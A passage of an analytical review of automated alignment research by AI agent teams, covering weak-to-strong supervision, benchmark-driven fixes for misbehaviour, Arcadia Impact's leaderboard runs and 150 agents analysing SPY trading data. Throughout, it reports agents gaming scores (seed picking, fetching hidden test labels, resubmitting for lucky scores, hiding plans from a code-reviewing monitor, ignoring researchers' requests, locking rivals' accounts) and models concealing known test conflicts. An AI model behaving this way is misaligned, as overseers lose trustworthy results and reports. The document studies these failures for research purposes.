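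The best method's result on mathematics is strong evidence that the agents had found more than a quirk of the chat data, because they had settled the method's components before anyone tried it on mathematics. Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy use of the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code than for mathematics. A method of this kind transfers only to tasks that the strong model can already do fairly well.

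The same dependence appeared when the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people find helpful. The method first asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and takes the strength of its preference as a first estimate. It then estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on examples of that type, combines the two estimates to correct the teacher's labels, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It repeats the correction twice, using the student's new predictions.

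On Claude Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the untrained model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first. Anthropic's more general explanation is that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they work with.

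Accounts of this test differ on which method the researchers tried. Anthropic's announcement refers to the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning method failed in production. But the technical report identifies the method tested as the label-correcting one, whose PGR on the chat data was 0.78, well below the best result of 0.97. The production test therefore provides little evidence about the best method. The researchers also made only one attempt, so it is unclear whether the method does not work on larger models or they had not yet adapted it properly.

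### High scores without the weak teacher

Some agents raised their scores in ways unrelated to weak-to-strong supervision. In the mathematics dataset, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. The solutions in the code dataset came from several language models, and an agent worked out which solutions probably came from the same model and which of these groups contained more correct programs. Other agents wrote and ran tests for the programs, which revealed the right label without help from the teacher or the student.

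Agents also selected random seeds by their scores. In an extreme case, one agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the highest-scoring version, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Some agents used the scoring service to obtain test labels that the researchers had meant to keep hidden.

Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. They had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they changed the environment to prevent them, the agents found others. They therefore ran the main search only on the chat data, which proved harder to exploit.

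The out-of-distribution tests did not expose the shortcuts in mathematics and code because the shortcuts came from patterns that the training and test sets shared. Such tests catch methods that rely on something found in their training data but usually not in new data. In mathematics, models' wrong answers tend to differ while their right answers agree, so the most common answer can be a good guide on difficult contest problems as well as easier ones. In code, a model that writes more correct programs than the others will probably also do so on harder tasks.

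More varied test data would have caught some of these shortcuts, but not necessarily all. Choosing the most common answer often gives the right label, but it shows nothing about how a strong model can learn from a weak one, which the experiment was meant to study. Since the PGR measures only accuracy, someone has to read the method to find out whether it uses the teacher at all.

### Whether such research is already practical

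Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical when a score can measure the outcome. Agents are cheap, they made progress in directions that the researchers expected to fail, and people needed far less time to understand and check the methods than to invent them. If that is right, people's main remaining work is to design tests that agents can improve on without gaming them. Anthropic is more cautious about how widely this applies. It says the problem was unusually suitable for automation because it had one objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

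In an August 2026 follow-up, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each kind, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

The new design blocked several of the April shortcuts. Agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and a separate program tested it on questions the agents never saw. Before each run, another model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. The agents also had to describe and justify each method before they knew its result, so they couldn't invent a rationale afterwards.

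The score depended on how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, combined as a geometric mean. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two of three benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 percent.

According to Anthropic's summary of the follow-up, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. For all ten misbehaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The researchers then ran Petri, a tool in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the responses. The chosen methods improved almost all of these ratings, including on models up to 4.7 times as large.

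This is broader evidence of transfer than the April experiment gave, but the held-out benchmarks had to involve the same mechanism as those the agents worked on. For example, a method that stopped a model from lying under pressure did not also have to stop it from lying when instructed to.

For seven of the ten problems, Chen and colleagues also collected proposals from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

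The most striking figures are for deception. Anthropic's summary says that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers 20 percent, but the human figure is the average of the human proposals. It also says that the agents' best method was 20 percent better than the best human one. Those two methods shared a central idea, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

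In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) question how far success on such problems generalises. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where they cannot. They argue that alignment research depends on fuzzy judgments even when an experiment looks crisp, because someone has to decide what a good score implies about a model's behaviour elsewhere. They also expect agents with shared training to make related mistakes.

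Chen and colleagues reply that benchmarks chosen in advance, not open-ended human judgment, determined whether a method worked in their study. This removes one source of error but makes the result depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In their own experiments, one team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9 percent.

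They repeated the test with three teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but their best methods had an average effect close to zero on the benchmarks they had not seen. The April agents had also worked with a single dataset, which may help explain why their methods transferred unevenly.

A score that covers many problems can still reward the wrong behaviour. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but it refused harmless requests noticeably more often than the original model. The researchers had anticipated this and set a limit on such refusals. The best version that met all their conditions scored 21.6, so without the limit they would have reported more than twice the improvement.

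Other side effects were harder to detect. Chen and colleagues tested whether each method damaged the model's general abilities, but with a few hundred questions per test, they could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated in its results that the methods preserve general capability. The later version says they "largely" preserve it and omits "reliably" from the title.

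The follow-up also shows that the winning method on a leaderboard can be little better than one from the middle. On deception, where Petri rates harmful behaviour from 1 to 10, the untrained model scored 7.5. The winner lowered this to 5.7 and a method from the middle lowered it to 5.4, a difference within the uncertainty. On prompt injection, a method from the middle achieved most of the winner's improvement. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each problem, so they cannot tell whether the gains really level off. Still, much of the agents' effort to get from a good score to the best one may have produced little real benefit.

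Gaming continued, though it rarely affected the results. A monitoring model searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or hid a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed the code. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported method. The count includes only cheating the monitor could recognise, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

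The follow-up had more success with a commercial model than the April experiment. The agent searched for a solution directly on that model, so nobody had to transfer a method from a smaller one. Chen and colleagues gave the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

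But the agent had selected this set by its performance on the same audit, so the 65 percent is the best of many attempts, not the result of a fresh test. The audit also covered only the ten problems the agent was trying to fix, while a released model has to behave well in many other situations.

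## Competing agents that chase a leaderboard

A few of the agents in Chen and colleagues' follow-up resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. At Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, whole groups of agents ended up doing little else. Its researchers' LessWrong post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three experiments in which agents competed for first place on a leaderboard, and the researchers were happiest with the experiment whose leaderboard turned out to be useless.

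In each run, a group of four to six Claude agents works on one task for about 16 hours and submits a couple of hundred findings. Each finding is a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that others can read and comment on, with a hypothesis and a result. A program scores it on a held-out metric and posts the score. As in Anthropic's experiment with nine agents, the agents can read each other's work and use each score to adjust their next submission to the held-out metric.

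### Asking an agent what it is doing

Nobody at Arcadia Impact could read everything the agents wrote. The researchers tried judging runs by final score, by surveying the people in charge and by analysing transcripts in detail, but they found a method they call a check-in more useful.

For a check-in, researchers branch an agent's conversation partway through the run and ask the branch what its current goal is, in its own words, and whether it would behave differently if there were no other workers, no leaderboard and no single winner. A judge model then rates how well the stated goal and the agent's behaviour match what the researchers wanted, from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended outcome). Researchers can also do check-ins after the run has ended. They can plot the scores over time to find which parts of the logs to read.

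### A run that looked sound

In one run the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts. A bundle might combine the colour red, a dog and a triangle. A model that had learned the bundle could fill in the rest when given some of its parts. The agents were scored on the model's accuracy on held-out examples, provided that the model stayed coherent.

The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The best score had also risen in steady steps, although repeating the same attempt can produce such steps by luck.

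Check-in scores fell at three points. One agent had stopped its own run to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public metric, which agents could use freely, was "uninformative", and was optimising directly against the held-out one. A third had concluded that the differences among its best configurations were mostly noise, and submitted ten or more near-duplicates in a row. It explained in the check-in that only its highest score would count, so each near-duplicate was another chance at a higher score. It added that it would have stopped "much earlier" without the competition.

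Copying a better method can be sensible, but the other two practices make the final score less trustworthy. Arcadia Impact's researchers think the gaming did not spoil the run overall, which is plausible given how long the agents worked normally.

### A run with no score left to raise

Another group of agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive later training. Scores reached the metric's maximum immediately, so the agents could not gain by raising them further. They designed harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and reached a result that the researchers consider correct and useful.

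The researchers call this by far their most successful run. They think the agents were free to pursue the spirit of the task because they could no longer pursue its letter. That may be right, but the tasks also differed between runs. Whether a behaviour survives further training is a factual question, and an agent can make the test harder by training the model more aggressively, while a persuasive essay offers no such obvious next step.

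Agents do not reliably design good tests. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent working alone built a benchmark and revised it over ten rounds. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the result, which left little room for a better model to score higher. When people gave the agent a detailed specification and source material, Opus 5 scored 65.9 on one resulting benchmark and 84.4 on another. The comparison rests on a single unaided run, in which the agent also chose its own subject. Arcadia Impact's agents had a clearer goal and working methods to try their tests on, but someone still had to check that the new tests measured the right thing.

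### A blog post scored by an AI judge

The remaining group had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions by talking to it. An AI judge rated the post on several criteria. The experimenters hoped that the agents would gradually add evidence and improve the argument.

After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed except in wording and sentence order. The agents had learned almost immediately how the judging worked and that it was noisy. One noted that the same text had scored 5.75 and then 3.0 in a debate that was part of the judging, while scores across all drafts ranged from 3.0 to 7.33. Luck alone could move a text's score by more than 60 percent of that range. All the agents ended up resubmitting the same text and waiting for a new high score.

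The researchers tried three ways to stop the agents from resubmitting their old text. First, they posted comments asking the agents to try new things. The agents reworded the post a little more boldly, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. Next, the researchers changed the weights of the score, and the agents discovered that half of it now came from an AI debater. They staged debates with their own models, concluded that the scores were noisy, and went back to resubmitting. Finally, the researchers supplied a draft that a person had been writing independently. The agents submitted it, saw a low score, and returned to their old text.

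According to Arcadia Impact, these requests conflicted with the original instruction to maximise the score, and the agents put that instruction first. Under every intervention, another submission could still raise an agent's score but never lower it. Averaging all of a text's scores would have removed most of the benefit of resubmitting it, although agents could still have disguised a copy with trivial edits.

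Telling agents in advance what takes priority may also help. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. Five of the models cheated in 65 to 100 percent of attempts. When the researchers added an instruction that the specification took priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, none of the models cheated in 280 further attempts. But these agents had the instruction from the start, whereas Arcadia Impact's agents received theirs after they had settled into a strategy.

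The blog post run is poor evidence about open-ended research in general, because its prompt fixed the conclusion in advance. Arcadia Impact's researchers acknowledge that agents told to argue for only one position may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable. But the prescribed conclusion does not explain the resubmissions very well, since an agent in the concept run did much the same without one. In both cases, the score was noisy and only the best value counted.

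### How much of this is due to competition

The agent that submitted near-duplicates blamed the competition. But all three groups had a leaderboard, so the runs cannot show what the agents would have done without one.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for debates. Four models discussed a question either normally or after a warning that only one could win and the loser would be removed, which is a much harsher threat than a leaderboard. With the warning, accuracy on difficult search questions fell from 24 to 20 percent. The factual accuracy rating of persuasive essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models exaggerated their own contributions and attacked each other more. Their behaviour changed most on tasks without a right answer, which fits the failure in the blog post. Comments from an impartial judge raised the essays' rating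 to 0.36 but reduced accuracy on the search questions to 10 percent.

Other evidence suggests that rivalry has less effect on cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests of five models in text games that contained opportunities to cheat. Changing how the prompt described the opponent made little difference to how much the models cheated, while harder games led to more cheating in most cases.

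Agents also copy cheating from teammates they aren't competing with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. In teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 4 percent cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94 percent cheated after they saw a cheat marked as accepted. A leaderboard with public submissions is similar because it shows agents both a trick and proof that it works.

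Agents were also more likely to copy a cheat despite a warning if it had already been accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent still copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one that the record marked as accepted. Arcadia Impact's comments likewise came after the leaderboard had rewarded resubmission. The parallel is limited, because Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model that Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Arcadia Impact's agents ran on other Claude models.

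Hiding the agents' work from each other would stop such copying, but it would also lose the benefit of sharing. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of ten agents that shared a forum with ten agents working separately. On a task about classifying the nodes of a network, the teams averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. Eight of the 12 tasks showed the same pattern. Scores did not keep rising with team size. On all four tasks where the researchers tested a team of 100, it scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten did better than one team of 100, so splitting agents into smaller teams can keep much of the benefit of sharing while limiting how far a bad idea spreads.

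Conflict becomes much worse when only one agent can succeed. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. The copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and locked each other's accounts and shut down each other's programs. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98 percent of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Only one of Arcadia Impact's agents could come first, but all of them could improve the same post.

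### How far to believe a check-in

An agent's account of itself is weak evidence, because the agent can lie or give the answer it expects the questioner to want. The second check-in question also mentions the competition, which may prompt the agent to blame it.

Ozer and Nti show how strong the effect of such prompting can be. They measured how steeply models discount delayed rewards by asking them to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation, but 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier answer. Ozer and Nti conclude that models treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

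They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 programming tasks. A check-in is a better test than a hypothetical dilemma because the agent answers with its recent work in view, but it may still not disclose a problem it knows about. In 97 percent of all cheating episodes, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the specification, but it explained this clearly in its report in only 30 percent. Kimi K3 gave a clear explanation in 70 of its 83 cases, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120.

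A check-in that goes badly is therefore more informative than one that goes well. If an agent admits to farming noise, a researcher can look for duplicates among its submissions, which still need checking even if the agent describes an admirable goal. The record of submissions should count for more than the agent's own account, because a simple program can find identical texts without relying on what the agent says.

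Readers cannot always tell from the record whether an agent repeated something to measure the noise or to exploit it. The check-in helped to distinguish the two in the concept run. Researchers could test whether the question about competition shapes the answers by asking some branches only the question about goals and others both questions.

### Private shorthand and biased readers

Agents' reports also become harder to understand as a run goes on. Late in the backdoor run, one agent wrote that its finding "completes the keying x meta 2x2". This probably means it had tested the last of four combinations of two components, but an outsider can't tell what "keying" and "meta" refer to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses this as a general tension, since shorthand that helps agents coordinate efficiently also makes their messages harder for people to understand.

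Familiar terms such as "independent confirmation" can also mislead. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents with shared notes that started from equivalent programs, added the same feature two minutes apart and got the same score. One then filed its duplicate as an independent confirmation.

Researchers tend to see what they expect when there is so much obscure material. Arcadia Impact's researchers suspect that people who already have an impression of a run ask their AI to search the logs for signs of it. The person in charge of the concept run overlooked gaming, while the person in charge of a repeat of the blog-post run dismissed that whole run, although check-ins found stretches of real work. Some agents had used outside AI models to test their claims. After a restart cleared its conversation, another agent stopped resubmitting rivals' posts and collected data from the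 Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It then lost first place and immediately went back to chasing the score.

The effect of the restart fits other results. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. Among fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents that had first worked with an empty record. Chen and colleagues start a fresh session after every iteration. The Alignment Forum case suggests that the benefit may not last if the new session soon encounters the same leaderboard.

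Having another model check the logs only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues built HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can locate cheating, and found that current agents do not do it well enough. The remaining errors may also be hard to catch, because Bowkis and colleagues report that when agents optimise for approval, their mistakes become concentrated among those that human reviewers tend to miss.

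### What happened again when the runs were repeated

Arcadia Impact repeated the backdoor run with one fewer agent. The new group of agents also concluded that the metric was saturated, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

To repeat the blog post's experiment, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, changed the number of agents, extended the run from 6 to 16 hours and did not intervene. The agents again resubmitted identical text, which one agent called "a near-zero-downside probe". Without anyone suggesting it, both groups also found the same unusual evidence. They examined Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, noticed that one of its test suites specifies a Claude model by default, and calculated what share of the framework's code changes Claude had written.

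Such coincidences are common among related models. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, all four agents built on the same public collection of reasoning examples within the first hour. Agreement between two groups of Claude agents is therefore weaker evidence than a replication by different models or by people.

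If agents tend to find the same weakness in a score each time, a short trial can expose it before a long run begins. Two repeats are too few to show how reliably this happens, but in the blog-post run the agents began exploiting the judge almost immediately, so a short trial would probably have revealed the problem.

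## 150 agents given the same stock-market data

Arcadia Impact's agents could see each other's scores and copy each other's text, so their agreement was hard to interpret. Gao and Xiao initially removed both influences by having each of their 150 agents work alone on the same data and questions, with no score to raise. The agents then saw comments and other agents' reports and revised their work, so the answers they reached alone can be compared with their revised ones.

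### Six questions about one fund

All the agents were copies of Claude Code, 100 running on the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on the more expensive Opus 4.6. Their data covered 2015 to 2024 and included every trade and every change in the best available prices for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. For each of six features of the market, an agent had to choose a measure, estimate its average yearly change and report a standard error.

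The design follows the human study by Menkveld and colleagues. In the first stage, the agents worked alone. In the second, each revised its report after reading comments from two AI reviewers, one built on each model. In the third, every agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its own again. The table gives the nonstandard error (the interquartile range of the 150 estimates) at each stage, in percentage points a year.

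| Feature of the market | Median first estimate (% a year) | Nonstandard error, working alone | After written review | After the top five reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.2 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Volatility within the day | 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Market efficiency | −0.1 | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Realised spread (what a trader who posts prices earns per trade) | 4.8 | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
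| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.3 | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |
| Trading volume | 5.8 | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |

### Shares or dollars

The instructions did not define trading volume. The 90 agents that measured it in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1 percent a year, while the 60 that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6 percent.

Both can be right because dollar volume is the number of shares times their price. If people trade 100 million shares a day at $200, the dollar volume is $20 billion. If they later trade 70 million shares at $500, it is $35 billion, so the number of shares has fallen by 30 percent while the amount of money has risen by 75 percent. For small changes, the growth rate of dollar volume is roughly the growth rate of shares plus the growth rate of the price. The agents' two trends are 10.7 points apart, which is therefore roughly the yearly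 rise in the fund's price. (Gao and Xiao write that the price about doubled over the decade, but the gap suggests a steeper rise.)

The agents' own standard errors did not reveal this. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), a follow-up to the experiment, reports that all 150 volume estimates were statistically significant. Agents that chose the same measure also hardly differed, with a nonstandard error of 0.25 points for dollars and 0.11 for shares. The overall figure of 10.69 is the distance between the two groups. The median is also a poor summary, since it shows growth only because more agents chose dollars. If 16 of those 90 agents had counted shares instead, the median would have shown a decline.

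Agents also fall into groups on other data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) re-examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and rated how strongly each analysis supported a yes. The agents' ratings bunched around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the 29 human teams' ratings were spread more evenly.

A small nonstandard error can also be misleading. In the follow-up, Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex models. All but one measured volume in shares, and the nonstandard error for volume fell to 1.7 points. Anyone who saw only those results would have thought the question nearly settled. The one agent that measured volume in dollars found growth of 5.8 percent a year.

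### How much a definition helps

For the quoted spread, the instructions specified exactly what to measure, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed. The choice between fitting the trend to the spread itself or to its logarithm explains 88 percent of the small variation in their estimates.

Gao and Xiao conclude that agents disagree most when a question leaves the measure open. The results for volume and the quoted spread fit this well, but those for the other questions fit less well. The instructions also defined the realised spread, as a comparison of the trade price with the midpoint between the best prices "some time after the trade", but did not specify how long to wait or whether larger trades should count for more. The nonstandard error was 5.28 points. For volatility, the instructions gave no formula at all, yet the agents nearly agreed. They seem to share a default measure for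 volatility but not for volume.

Market efficiency shows how a detail of the calculation can reverse the sign of a result. The instructions described an efficient price as a random walk, in which past price changes do not help to predict the next one. One way to test this is the autocorrelation, ρ, the correlation between one return and the next, which is 0 for a random walk. Another is the variance ratio, which compares returns over *q* periods with returns over one:

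VR(q) = variance of q-period returns / (q × variance of one-period returns)

This ratio is 1 for a random walk. The two measures are closely related, since VR(2) = 1 + ρ. Ratios over longer periods also depend on the correlations between returns further apart.

With either measure, an agent must also decide whether to track the signed value or only its distance from the random-walk value. If the autocorrelation moves from −0.04 to −0.10, for example, the signed value falls and the absolute value rises, but both changes mean that the market has become less efficient. Among agents that used autocorrelation, the median trend was +1.6 percent a year for absolute values and −0.6 percent for signed ones. In a summary that lists only the direction of each estimate, these would appear to be opposite findings, even when both indicate the same change in efficiency.

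### The models' habits

Many of these choices depended on the model. All 50 Opus agents measured market efficiency with variance ratios, while 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. For the quoted spread, 86 percent of Opus agents and 10 percent of Sonnet agents fitted the trend to the logarithm of the spread. The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six questions. Someone who ran only Opus, even many times, might never have seen an agent use autocorrelation and could easily have assumed that variance ratios were the standard method.

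These habits account for only part of the disagreement. For most questions, the original figures do not support the follow-up paper's claim that much of the variation comes from differences between models. An agent's model explains 45 percent of the variance for the quoted spread, where there was little variance, and at most 13 percent for the four other questions with a published figure. Agents running on the same model can disagree about as much as possible, as the Sonnet agents did on trading volume, where they split evenly between dollars and shares. Mixing models still adds methods that one model would never choose.

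### What changed after the reviews and the top reports

After reading the written reviews, 42 percent of agents changed a measure and 44 percent changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point. But 28 percent of the estimates moved towards the median and 36 percent moved away from it, so the nonstandard error changed by less than 11 percent on every question. Gao and Xiao explain that the reviewers criticised different things in different reports, which gave the agents no common direction. In the human study, the nonstandard error fell by 47 percent over four stages, though that study used different questions and data.

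The top five reports had a much larger effect, reducing the nonstandard error by 80 to 99 percent within the families of measures that converged, according to Gao and Xiao. For trading volume, however, the reduction reflects a change in which agents were compared, not closer agreement among the same agents. The nonstandard error among agents that counted shares fell from 0.11 to 0.001 points, but 78 of the 88 agents in the final group had started out with dollars. Only ten agents counted shares in both the first and the last stage, and their estimates were as close together at the start as at the end.

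On two questions, the top reports made the agents disagree more. For market efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios. Two of the top reports used the signed version, and some agents copied it while others took absolute values. The signed version gave growth of about 5.5 percent a year, and the absolute version gave almost no change.

On volatility, only 1 percent of the agents at first treated 2020 and 2022 as exceptional years, which excludes their turbulence from the trend. By the end, 96 percent did. This widened the nonstandard error, but it changed the estimates themselves more. The agents had nearly agreed that volatility grew by about 3 percent a year, and they now found 0.2 or 1.2 percent, depending on whether they used logarithms. Their first answers were so close partly because almost none of them had considered this adjustment.

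### Evidence or imitation

Agents that converge after reading good work may have learned something. On price impact, four of the top five reports measured how far the price moved after individual trades. After reading the top reports, 58 of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio (the size of the price change divided by dollar volume) switched to the trade-level measure, and all 84 that already used it kept it. This would be expected if the top reports had made a convincing case. But the two measures capture different aspects of the market, so the agents that had used the Amihud ratio were not necessarily wrong.

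Trading volume is a better test because the top reports disagreed on how to measure it. Two used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. Of the agents that started with dollars, 87 percent switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that started with shares switched to dollars. Shares can't be both better and worse than dollars, so these agents can't all have been following the evidence.

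Only 9 percent of agents kept their original measure, whereas about 40 percent would have if each had copied one of the five reports at random. The changes were therefore more systematic than the near-random reshuffle Gao and Xiao describe. The instructions asked for "another revised version", which the agents may have read as a request to do something different. Ozer and Nti suspected that models changed their answers to a repeated question for the same reason.

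Where the agents converged, their 150 final reports are not 150 independent confirmations, because the agents all drew on the same five reports, which AI reviewers had selected. Those reviewers gave higher ratings to agents that measured volume in dollars, as most did, so agents earned high ratings partly by making the common choice. The first-stage agreement on the quoted spread is stronger evidence because no agent had seen another's result, although copies of a model can still share a mistake.

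Research on simpler tasks suggests that models imitate their peers most on the tasks they find hardest. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found this in each of the twelve models it tested on nine tasks. Telling agents to be more independent, however, can also make them less open to their peers' right answers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study of 23 models in which measures that helped a model resist its peers' wrong answers generally had this effect.

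### The same task as the human teams

Gao and Xiao could not compare their agents directly with people, because the human teams had analysed a different market and mostly different questions. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 do the human teams' original task 158 times. The data were confidential, so the model received only a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran. Huang and colleagues use "AI error" to mean a systematic difference from the human results, which need not be a mistake.

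GPT-5.2 used a much narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 158 runs fitted a straight-line trend to estimate the change in market efficiency, while only 36 percent of the human teams did so and 58 percent averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. Straight-line trends were also the choice of all the agents run by Gao and Xiao, who suspected that the wording of their instructions had encouraged it. But GPT-5.2 had the same instructions as the human teams, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

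None of the 158 runs corrected for outliers, while about a third of the human teams did. A model that can't look at the data has less reason to clean them, but 85 percent of Gao and Xiao's agents, which could look, did not treat outliers either. However, no run averaged daily relative changes and scaled the result up to a year, as some human teams did. Huang and colleagues show that this method can produce a huge bias.

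Other habits may depend on the set-up as well as the model. GPT-5.2 measured market efficiency with variance ratios in 71 percent of the runs, whereas 25 of Gao and Xiao's 35 Codex agents, built on closely related models, used autocorrelation. The data and tools also differed, so it is unclear from these results whether the models, data or tools caused the difference.

The model used fewer methods than the human teams, but its answers were not always closer together. Its range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was narrower than the human teams' on five of the six questions, but its nonstandard error was smaller on only three, about equal on one and larger on two. On the share of clients' trades made with market orders, the nonstandard error was 4.1 points for the model and 0.8 for the human teams. This counts against Gao and Xiao's suggestion that the disagreement among agents is a plausible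 lower limit for the disagreement among people.

Huang and colleagues' runs also involved a choice much like the one between dollars and shares. To test whether clients' share of total trading volume had changed, about half of the runs measured volume in euros and half in numbers of contracts, yet the nonstandard error was only 0.1 points. The price affects both the clients' volume and the total, so it almost cancels out in the ratio. An undefined measure is therefore a problem only when the possible definitions lead to different answers, and the simplest way to find out is to calculate both.

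### Removing the randomness

One might try to avoid the problem by making the model less random. A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks a less probable continuation, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) tested this in 480 attempts with six models. The models had to use twelve years of data on public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick to find out whether the share of reappointments depends on how many appointments a department makes in a year.

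The instructions specified the regression, but attempts with identical settings gave different slopes, in some cases even at temperature zero. Most of the differences arose before the regression, when the code prepared the data. For instance, the models sorted records or treated missing department names differently, which changed who counted as reappointed. In practice the disagreement was small, since most attempts found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had. The models wrote their code without seeing any results, so an agent that can inspect its output might catch some of these problems.

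Even a perfectly repeatable model would not solve the problem. If all 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents had measured volume in dollars, their results would have matched, but the experiment would not have shown that measuring it in shares reverses the answer.

### Listing the choices instead

Running many agents is also a wasteful way to find out which choices matter, because most of them arrive at the same few methods. In their follow-up, Gao and Xiao instead had one agent list the possible choices in a published study and another reject the invalid ones before anyone saw a result. Other agents then ran the remaining combinations and checked the code.

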